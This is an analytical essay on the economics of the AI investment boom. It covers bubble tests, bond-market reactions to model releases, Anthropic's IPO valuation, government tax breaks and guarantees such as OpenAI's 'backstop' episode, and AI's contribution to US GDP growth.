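Factories gained little from electricity at first. Many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The big gains came decades later, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the work. Many companies are now making the same mistake with AI, according to executives who spoke to Peck. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told her that AI had made it faster to write code but not to decide what to do with it. Banks are also delaying projects because they might be liable if an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want.

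Anthropic has an unusual view of this question because it uses its own product so heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company's staff wrote more code, made more sales and processed more contracts per person as they adopted AI tools. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people's attention became the limiting factor. Some employees now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents.

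*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes a broader argument about such bottlenecks. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They want institutions to look for ways to speed up the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

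Someone who expects much more powerful AI could reply that such AI will remove these bottlenecks itself. An agent that can do a whole job needs less supervision than one that does parts of it. New companies can also build around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that fail to change. This reply has some support from programming, where companies have changed how they work within about two years.

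Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents do much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. This complicates their argument, because it means some of the delay comes from what AI still can't do.

Comparing companies that use the same models could help to separate the two causes. If gains depend mainly on how quickly organisations change, companies that have reorganised should gain far more than those that haven't. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, offers some support for this. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. But Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and satisfied ones may have been more willing to talk.

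Investors risk relying on a promise that is right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about when the money will arrive. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* found in August 2026 that large companies were raising AI spending even though they faced a payback period of five to six years. That is at least as long as the five years a server might last. Developers collect fees in the meantime, so the wait hurts them only if customers lose patience and spend less.

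If that happens, even a short delay is expensive. The $1,000 server that had to earn $264 a year for five years would have to earn $487 in each of the last three if it earned nothing in the first two. Alphabet could cover the gap with its advertising profits, but a company like CoreWeave, which relies on borrowed money, could run out of cash before the customers arrived.

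## Do share prices and investment plans depend on exaggerated promises?

A company that builds data centres years before customers pay for them has to rely on a forecast. Critics think that forecast comes from exaggerated promises. At least three other explanations would account for the spending, and they lead to different predictions.

| Why the money flows | What should happen if this is right |
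|---|---|
| Investors believe inflated promises | Spending and share prices rise with bold forecasts and fall when the forecasts fail, whatever customers are buying |
| Customers already want more than companies can supply | Spending follows orders, and new machines fill up as soon as they work |
| Companies fear losing a race in which the winner takes most | Companies match their rivals' spending even if the industry as a whole will earn little, and companies outside the race hold back |
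| AI is a bet worth making at low odds | Investors pay even though they think failure is likely, and prices swing widely on modest news |

More than one can be true, since Microsoft's board and a pension fund may have different reasons for putting money into AI.

### When a bet that will probably fail is sensible

Suppose a $10 billion project has a 20 percent chance of being worth $70 billion and an 80 percent chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.2 × $70 billion, or $14 billion, which is $4 billion more than it costs. An investor who can afford many such projects should fund them, even though about four out of five will fail.

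She can invest without believing that success is likely, but the 20 percent has to be about right. If the true chance is 10 percent, the expected value is $7 billion and she loses $3 billion on average. Exaggeration can therefore do harm even when nobody promises success, because a founder who claims a 20 percent chance when the true chance is 10 percent makes a bad bet look good.

Sensible bets can also add up to too much building. Imagine that five companies each spend $10 billion for an equal chance of winning an entire market worth $70 billion. Each company faces the same good bet as before, but together they spend $50 billion on a market that one $10 billion project could have served. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) think the AI industry may resemble this. They cite 1980 work by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz,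 who showed that companies in winner-take-all research races spend more in total than they would if they cooperated.

Overconfidence makes the waste worse. If each of the five companies puts its own chance at 40 percent, the chances add up to 200 percent. Each would be willing to spend up to $28 billion to win a $70 billion market, for a total of up to $140 billion. They could misjudge their rivals in this way even if every promise about the technology were accurate.

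### What the spending implies

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works for the investment firm Point72, used companies' capital expenditure to infer what their managers must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion in 2022. If that spending only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of their equipment wore out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. By the Wachters' figures, the five companies will spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

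The model assumes that companies expand their equipment in proportion to the AI sector's productivity. Let x be the factor by which productivity rises. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old equipment and expand the total from $620 billion to $620 billion times x. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger total. In billions of dollars,

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x)

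The solution is x ≈ 2.7, so the spending breaks even only if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive. More than 40% of the $2,452 billion is the economists' own estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the companies had given formal guidance.

This calculation assumes that managers are spending sensibly, so it cannot test whether they are. If they had planned to spend half as much, the same formula would have given 1.6. Wachter and Wachter accept this and say they have measured what managers believe, which could be wrong if there is a bubble.

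In the economists' model, a 2.7-fold rise adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Their higher figure, 58 points, requires two further jumps of the same size. They assumed a 50 percent chance of a jump in each of two years because that expresses the greatest uncertainty, so the 58-point figure does not come from the spending data.

Even 5 points is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. But 5 points is tiny compared with what Dario Amodei describes. Wachter and Wachter translate his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into $52 trillion of extra output a year, about 22 times what the AI sector produces in their model at the end of 2027. If managers fully believed Amodei, they would want to build much more than they are building.

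They might not be able to, because electricity and finished buildings are scarce. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, reports that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment before it could install it. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, after delays at other companies' data centres. This fits strong present demand, since what is missing is power and buildings, not customers. It also fits a race, because a company that is afraid of falling behind may buy chips before it can plug them in. (Amazon says that storing hardware near its sites is routine.)

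Present demand can't explain all of the investment. The five companies' spending rose by half in 2024, when Anthropic earned only $386 million, so much of the early building must have relied on forecasts. Some of today's demand also depends on forecasts. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on large commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI relies on its investors to help pay for such commitments.

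*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes an infrastructure race among Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and notes that Apple has been much more cautious. Apple's managers heard the same promises, but Apple has no large business renting out computing power, so it had fewer orders to fill and less to lose by staying out.

Developers also missed several promised deadlines in 2025 and 2026, while spending roughly doubled. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the critics' explanation, although promises without deadlines could still have kept investors interested. The hyperscalers' plans seem to depend on a forecast of fast growth but not on the boldest promises. OpenAI is more vulnerable, because investors who stopped believing in its future could stop funding its losses.

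### How bond investors reacted to new models

If investors really expect AI to transform the economy, that should affect prices not directly connected to AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for this effect in US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return its buyer locks in. When more people want the bond, its price rises and its yield falls.

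The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term bond yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Many other events move bonds, so the economists repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They looked at the 15 trading days before and after each release. After correcting for the number of bonds they had tested, they estimated a probability of about 4 percent that chance would produce so large a movement. When they used 30 days on each side, the probability was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

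The economists also divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Only the 17 releases that looked like faster progress coincided with a clear fall in yields. The probability of a chance result was below 1 percent in the shorter period and 4 percent in the longer one. Yields still fell when the economists dropped any three releases, though the result was sometimes no longer statistically significant. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of the periods overlap.

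The fall in yields was a surprise, because standard theory predicts a rise. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or who think they may be dead by then, have less reason to save now, so borrowers should have to offer them higher interest.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible reasons for the opposite result.

- Investors may have become more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction. In a simple model, each release would have cut expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. (An extreme outcome could also be such abundance that money stops mattering.) The economists find these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.
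- The gains may go to other people. An office worker who owns no shares may expect AI to lower her wages, and save more in safe bonds, even though the economy as a whole is growing.
- Wealthy shareholders may save most of what they gain from AI and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. The cost of insuring against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this one.

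The economist Daniel Björkegren built on an earlier version of the study and found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, a difference that any explanation also has to account for.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, AI raises the interest rate on safe debt by about half a percentage point. Both studies suggest that investors expect AI to have large effects, but their results differ on how those effects change interest rates, so at least one of the models leaves out something important.

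The study mentions only briefly that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no clear reaction to the releases. This may be its best evidence on the argument about promises, because if excitement around launches were inflating AI shares, Nvidia's should have risen. However, shareholders might have expected the releases and bought earlier. The bond result concerns working products that people could try, so it is weak evidence of how investors respond to speeches and forecasts.

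### Testing for a bubble directly

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) compare an asset's price, P, with its estimated value, F, based on forecast cash flows, to test for a bubble. They measure the gap as log P − log F. A share priced at $100 with an estimated value of $50 has a gap of about 0.69. They would combine this measure with other signs, such as prices that rise ever faster, weak sales and excited news coverage.

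A large gap may mean that the share is too expensive or that the forecast is too low. No statistical test can fully separate these two causes, so Wang and Chen want several kinds of evidence before they call anything a bubble. Their conclusions, based mainly on a review of published evidence, differ between parts of the industry.

| Part of the industry | Main evidence | Verdict in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
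| Leading chip makers | Large revenue and high margins, helped by scarcity | Largely supported by real earnings |
| Hyperscalers | Strong finances, but heavy spending | Largely supported by real earnings |
| Data-centre developers | Power shortages, and doubt about how long the assets stay useful | Speculative projects look like a bubble |
| Private model developers | Fast-growing revenue, but circular financing and optimistic profit forecasts | The most highly valued look like a bubble |
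| Makers of AI applications | Thin profits and products that rivals can copy | Many look like a bubble |

Wang and Chen don't apply one verdict to the whole industry, and Nvidia illustrates why. It reported $81.6 billion of revenue in a single quarter, so its share price does not depend on promises alone. Their verdict on model developers is now the most doubtful, because they reached it before Anthropic published its accounts.

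### What Anthropic's buyers paid for

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. It had planned to charge between $70 and $78. The final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, 34 percent higher, but the price had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The fall from the opening price reduced the company's market value by roughly $300 billion.

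Anthropic (2026) reported on 20 November that the banks handling the sale had increased it to $93.5 billion by using their right to buy more shares. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. All seven sell computing power or make the hardware behind it, so more than a fifth of the money came from companies with an interest in Anthropic's spending. Their purchases are weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than a pension fund's would be.

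To see what profit the price requires, suppose that investors want a return of 10 percent a year and receive no dividends for ten years. The company must then be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.10^10, or about $3.9 trillion, in 2036. If investors at that time pay 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic has to earn

$3.9 trillion / 25 ≈ $156 billion a year

| Change to the assumptions | Profit needed in 2036 |
|---|---|
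| None | $156 billion |
| Investors accept a return of 8 percent | $130 billion |
| Investors in 2036 pay only 20 times profit | $195 billion |
| Anthropic issues 2 percent more shares every year | $190 billion |
| The buyer paid the opening price of $111.50 | $209 billion |

If a quarter of revenue were profit after tax, a profit of $156 billion would require revenue of about $620 billion. That is almost as much as JPMorgan's analysts thought the whole industry would need each year to earn a fair return on its investment through 2030. It is also about nine times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic would have to grow by 25 percent a year for ten years to reach it.

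That growth would be much slower than the past year's, but sustaining it for a decade while rivals cut their prices would be much harder than growing quickly from a small base. The share price could also be fair if Anthropic will probably fail. A 20 percent chance of earning $780 billion a year, and otherwise nothing, has the same expected value as a certain $156 billion a year. The share price alone therefore can't show whether buyers expect steady growth or are betting on a small chance of enormous earnings.

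Some analysts thought the company was worth far less. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the research firm New Constructs estimated it could be worth as little as $144 billion. By the same arithmetic, that value would require a profit of only about $15 billion a year in 2036. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, before tax and the cost of staff shares, was already running at an annual rate of about $10 billion. An estimate that low makes sense only if growth nearly stops or rising costs offset it.

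In a video for investors, Amodei said "we can create an age of miracles" if "we do this right", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). But Anthropic's value has risen in line with its sales. In May investors valued it at $965 billion, about 21 times its annualised revenue for that quarter. The November price valued it at about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue. If growing excitement had caused the rise, the price should have risen faster than sales. Such promises may still help explain why investors pay 22 times revenue.

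### Why AI shares fell in the autumn

Chinese AI shares fell first. Sterling, citing Reuters, reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had dropped about 40 percent from its midyear peak by late October, erasing roughly $480 billion. The broader CSI 300 index lost 8.5 percent in October, its worst month in more than a decade. The size of the fall does not show whether investors had lost faith in AI or had only decided that the shares were overpriced.

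The fall in American shares had a clearer trigger. On 3 November the Democrats won the midterm elections, and voters in several places backed limits on data centres. Shares rose unusually strongly the next day, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026), although AI shares were already falling. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent on 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 5.5 percent and ended nearly 12 percent below its record of 6 October.

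Investors feared that new Democratic governors would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the capacity due to be added in the United States in 2028. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) also describes older worries about high interest rates, weak borrowers and the return on this spending.

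Nvidia's shares fell 9 percent and AMD's 17 percent, but Amazon's and Alphabet's fell only 2.2 percent each. This pattern fits a fear that fewer data centres would be built. Chip makers would lose sales, while companies that already own data centres might even benefit if computing power stayed scarce. If investors had suddenly stopped believing in AI, Amazon and Alphabet should have fallen sharply too. Some analysts wondered whether Anthropic would have to delay its share sale, but two weeks later it sold more shares than planned, at a higher price.

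A much deeper crash would not prove that promises had fooled investors either. Wang and Chen cite a 2009 model by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which shares in a new technology soar and then collapse even though every investor is rational. At first, nobody knows how productive the technology will be, and few people's income depends on it. Investors can spread that risk by owning other shares, so they pay high prices for the chance of a great success. As the technology succeeds and spreads, the whole economy comes to depend on it. Owning other shares no longer protects investors, so they demand a higher return, and prices fall.

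A standard formula shows the effect. A share that will pay a $4 dividend next year, growing by 5 percent a year, is worth 4 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $100, if investors want a return of 9 percent. Good news raises expected growth to 6 percent, and the share rises to $133. Then the technology spreads so widely that investors want a return of 11 percent, and the share falls 40 percent to $80, even though the good news was true.

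AI companies already make up so much of US index funds that ordinary investors can hardly avoid the risk of a crash in AI shares. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, such a crash is impossible to predict, though obvious afterwards. Wang and Chen cite historical evidence that is slightly more helpful to forecasters. After a sharp rise in an industry's shares, a crash became more likely, but average returns were not necessarily lower. Selling after every such rise would therefore have avoided some crashes without necessarily making an investor richer.

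## What do governments contribute, and what do they gain?

Governments help pay for the AI boom as well, mostly by collecting less tax from the companies that build it. They also lend money, guarantee loans, buy shares and AI services, and speed up permits. The table gives American examples. Adding up the amounts would be misleading, because a borrower may repay a loan, and a contract buys something the government wanted.

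| Form of support | Example | Legal basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone federal tax | Immediate write-off of equipment | The 2025 tax law, Public Law 119-21 | $362.7 billion over ten years, for all industries |
| Forgone state tax | Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment | State law | $928 million in fiscal 2023 |
| Cash for shares | About a tenth of the chip maker Intel, August 2025 | Grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | $8.9 billion |
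| Loan | Restart of a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy, November 2025 | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | $1 billion |
| Loan guarantee | Rebuilding of American Electric Power's transmission lines, October 2025 | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | $1.6 billion |
| Purchases | Defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025 | The Defence Department's power to buy prototypes | Up to $200 million each |
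| Permits | Faster approval of large data centres, July 2025 | Executive order | No direct cost |

The largest figure, for immediate tax write-offs, covers far more than AI. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, found that technology companies claimed about a fifth of corporations' immediate write-offs in 2022.

Foreign governments invest through funds they own. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and Singapore's GIC helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. These funds invest for a return, so their money is not a subsidy in the way a grant is. A state may also invest for other reasons, such as access to chips.

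### What an immediate write-off is worth

Tax rules, like accounting rules, normally make a company subtract the cost of long-lived equipment from its profit gradually. The 2025 law lets it subtract the whole cost in the year the equipment is put into use. Servers, networking gear and cooling equipment qualify, as Quartz notes, but the owner of the building that houses them has to spread the building's cost over 39 years.

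Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers and pays federal tax at 21 percent. Deducting their cost saves it $21 billion in tax with or without the 2025 law, which affects only the timing of the savings. The ordinary five-year schedule for computers spreads the deductions over six tax years because it treats all equipment as bought in the middle of the year.

| Year | Tax saved with immediate write-off | Tax saved on the ordinary schedule |
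|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 billion | $4.20 billion |
| 2 | Nothing | $6.72 billion |
| 3 | Nothing | $4.03 billion |
| 4 | Nothing | $2.42 billion |
| 5 | Nothing | $2.42 billion |
| 6 | Nothing | $1.21 billion |

The company pays $16.8 billion less in tax in the first year and $16.8 billion more over the next five. If it would otherwise have borrowed the money, the delay is worth about $1.7 billion today at 5 percent interest, or about $3.1 billion at 10 percent. The write-off is therefore like a discount of 2 or 3 percent on the servers.

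A company can keep postponing tax as long as it keeps buying. If it buys $100 billion of servers every year, after five years it will have postponed about $38 billion of tax, and that balance will not shrink until it buys less. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, compare this to an interest-free loan from the tax authority. They work for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks.

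A company without profits has no tax to postpone, so it can only save the deduction for later. OpenAI therefore gets little directly from the write-off, although the companies that rent it computing power may pass on some of their savings.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9 percent of their $315 billion in US profits in federal income tax for 2025, according to Gardner (2026) in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*. At the full rate they would have paid $51 billion more. Faster write-offs of equipment explain only $15.3 billion of the difference. Another $13.8 billion came from deducting research costs that an earlier law had made them spread over several years, and $9.7 billion came from share options.

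Senator Mark Warner wants to deny the write-off to AI data centres. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, who defend the write-off, estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, too little to be the main reason for a boom in which four hyperscalers plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026 alone.

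The write-off could still affect some investment decisions. *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Tax Policy Center, 2025) summarises research which found that such write-offs raise investment most at small companies and those short of cash. The hyperscalers are large, but most now spend more cash than they generate, so a first-year saving of $16.8 billion on every $100 billion of servers matters more to them than it used to.

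Exemptions from sales tax and tariffs are less prominent but can be worth more. Northern Virginia's sales tax is 6 percent, so an exemption on $100 billion of servers saves a company $6 billion, or about $4.7 billion given that it could have deducted the tax. The company saves again when it replaces the servers. The Trump administration has also exempted many AI components from its broad tariffs, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). A 10 percent tariff on $100 billion of imported servers would cost $10 billion.

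### Public funds in Europe and South Korea

Other governments rely more on funds that choose particular projects. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to bring together €200 billion for AI. Investors and companies had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission proposed to add €50 billion. The plan includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The €200 billion total is roughly equal to Amazon's capital expenditure for 2026.

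South Korea's National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025, plans to put 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) into advanced industries over five years, including 30 trillion won for AI. Half of the money is to come from government-guaranteed bonds, so taxpayers will bear some of the losses if projects fail. But the fund can also buy shares and profit if projects succeed.

An American company gets its tax write-off without officials choosing its project. This gives officials less chance to favour their friends, but they also can't ask for anything in return, and the public owns no part of what the company builds.

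### The "backstop" episode

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She said "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow a larger part of the cost. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied "Exactly," according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*.

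Under a federal guarantee, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose a lender would charge a risky company 9 percent interest on a $10 billion loan, but only 5 percent with a guarantee. The guarantee would save the company $400 million a year in interest. The government pays nothing at first, but if the company fails, taxpayers could owe the whole $10 billion.

Friar took back the word the same day, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the next day. Tom's Hardware reported that Sam Altman wrote hours later, "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". He accepted that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. He also said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, according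 to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*.

But OpenAI had already asked for other public help. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and parts of the power grid. The credit covers 35 percent of the cost, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). It could be worth up to $35 billion on $100 billion of equipment, many times the value of the immediate write-off. The government can also pay the credit in cash, so a company without profits could use it. DZRH News (2025) reported that Altman repeated the request on 7 November, the day after his denial.

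Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks that OpenAI was seeking loan guarantees and grants for its own data centres (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Her claim goes further than the request she cited, in which Lehane asked for grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers, to relieve shortages of goods such as transformers and copper. Warren was right about the tax credit, which Lehane explicitly wanted for data centres.

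Altman's denial was therefore consistent with Lehane's letter, but it left out some of what OpenAI wanted from the government. Unlike a guarantee, which costs taxpayers money if the borrower fails, a tax credit costs them money even if AI succeeds.

### Rivalry with China as a reason to pay

Lehane's October letter relied heavily on rivalry with China. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and called the difference an "electron gap". He wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The gap is real but smaller than the capacity figures imply, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less electricity per gigawatt than a nuclear or gas plant that runs most of the time.

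Anthropic made the same argument in March 2025, when it asked the White House for 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and for stricter limits on chip exports to China. Those limits might make Americans safer, but would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI (2025) wanted AI around the world to run on American technology and proposed working with the US government to help other countries build data centres. That would serve American foreign policy and bring OpenAI customers.

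Even if a Chinese lead would be dangerous, public money is justified only if private companies would otherwise build too little. Companies already spend so much on data centres that a shortfall there is doubtful. A shortfall in power lines is more plausible, because no single AI company has enough reason to pay for a line across several states that can take more than a decade to approve and also serves households and factories.

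In the October letter, Lehane based his case on jobs, electricity and China, and he gave few warnings of danger. He mentioned tests for biological and nuclear risks mainly because he wanted fewer legal obstacles to the testing, and he did not warn that AI might escape human control.

Danger was far more prominent seven months later. On 26 May 2026 Lehane (2026) asked the leaders of Congress for "strategic compute", a supply of chips, data centres and power that the government could use for the most advanced AI. He told them OpenAI had seen "a sharp jump in the ability of frontier systems to threaten critical infrastructure", and in their ability to help defend it. He also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

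This letter is direct evidence that a developer has used a warning to support a request for public money. OpenAI makes the systems that are becoming more dangerous and sells the defence against them, so the spending it asks for could bring it customers. But OpenAI warned about criminals and hostile states, and proposed more AI as the remedy. A warning like Jacob Coxon's, that AI itself could kill everyone, would be a poor argument for that spending, because a government that believed the warning might want to slow AI companies down.

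Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil stockpile, but conceded that the two differ. One difference is that oil keeps for decades, while AI chips can lose much of their value within a few years. A chip reserve would need continual replacement, which would be expensive for taxpayers and profitable for suppliers.

### How much of America's growth comes from AI?

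Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. If Amazon spends $100 on a server made in Mexico, American investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP doesn't change. If Amazon pays a Texan builder $100, GDP rises by $100.

Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from abroad, so estimates of AI's contribution to economic growth depend heavily on how they treat imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computer equipment. This spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14.

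The contribution was larger in the first quarter of 2026, at 0.73 percentage points after subtracting computer imports, or about a third of the 2.1 percent total growth. Sacks, who had left the White House in March, claimed that AI accounted for 75 percent of that quarter's growth, according to Fortune (2026). The economists' figures put the share at only about 56 percent, even without subtracting computer imports.

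Growth was stronger in the third quarter, estimated first at 3.4 percent and later at 4.3 percent, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). This comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly American work.

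Other economists get very different answers. James Knightley of ING attributed 50.2 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment, using a broad measure that does not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at "basically zero", as Gizmodo reported. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment net of imports provided about a fifth of growth in the first nine months of 2025. No estimate can isolate AI, because the national accounts have no category for it, and computer investment includes ordinary office laptops.

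The import share matters for policy because if companies stopped buying foreign servers, imports would fall along with investment, and GDP would lose much less than the headline spending suggests. Some builders and electricians could also move to other work. Dean Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks AI is already taking workers and materials from other construction. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, partly because data centres were displacing it.

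The greater danger to growth comes from a fall in share prices. Consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter, and Baker thinks gains on shares drove much of the increase. People who feel richer spend more, even if they never sell their shares. If AI shares crashed, they might spend less in restaurants and shops unrelated to AI.

### What the government earns from the boom

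The government also collects tax when people sell shares at a profit. The top federal rate on shares held for more than a year is 23.8 percent, so an early Anthropic employee who makes a $10 million profit could owe almost $2.4 million. According to American Action Forum, the Congressional Budget Office raised its forecast of tax receipts partly because higher asset values should bring larger gains. California depends even more on these gains because it taxes them like wages, at up to 13.3 percent.

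Corporate tax receipts, by contrast, had fallen by $86 billion, or 24 percent, by the summer of 2026 compared with the same part of the previous fiscal year, Thomson Reuters reports. Income and payroll taxes that people pay directly, rather than through their employers, had risen by $90 billion. These include tax on share gains, but also on many other kinds of income. The two changes roughly cancel out, and AI caused only part of each. Erica York, in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA*, expects the loss of corporate tax to be temporary, because companies that deduct the cost of a server now can't deduct it again later.

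The US government also takes a share of some chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration turned the 25 percent into a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

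This income is small. Sales of $10 billion would bring in $2.5 billion, about 0.05 percent of federal revenue. But the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the argument about national rivalry, because the government earns more when Chinese companies buy more of the chips they need to compete.

### Why a government might hesitate to slow AI

An official who considers slowing AI can expect visible losses, such as falling share prices and cancelled building projects. If the decision prevents a disaster, nobody will see that it did. The official therefore has a reason to hesitate, even if no company lobbies against it.

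Sacks expressed this worry in November 2025, while he was still in office, when he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers thought he was preparing the public for a bailout, which he denied the next day, according to Asianet Newsable. By May 2026 he was saying that stopping AI progress would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". His remarks show how an official can come to treat the industry's growth as the country's own, but they don't prove that this reasoning blocked any particular rule.

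Governments also have reasons to oppose the AI industry's growth. Data centres can raise electricity bills, and voters in several places backed limits on them in November's elections. A politician who fears those voters more than a fall in share prices may restrain the industry.

### The case for public money, and the case against it

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. National defence is the standard example. Private companies provide too little of public goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits. Some AI work is a public good. If a company uses AI to find a flaw in widely used free software, everyone who runs the repaired software is safer, including people who never paid the company.

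Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion and would earn the company that builds it $9 billion, but would bring other people $3 billion of benefits. The company won't build it, although the total benefit is $12 billion. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 billion would make the project profitable. But if the project would earn $11 billion, the company would build it anyway, and the same subsidy would only make its shareholders richer. Most commercial data centres probably resemble the second case, because customers pay to use them and companies are already building them as fast as they can get power.

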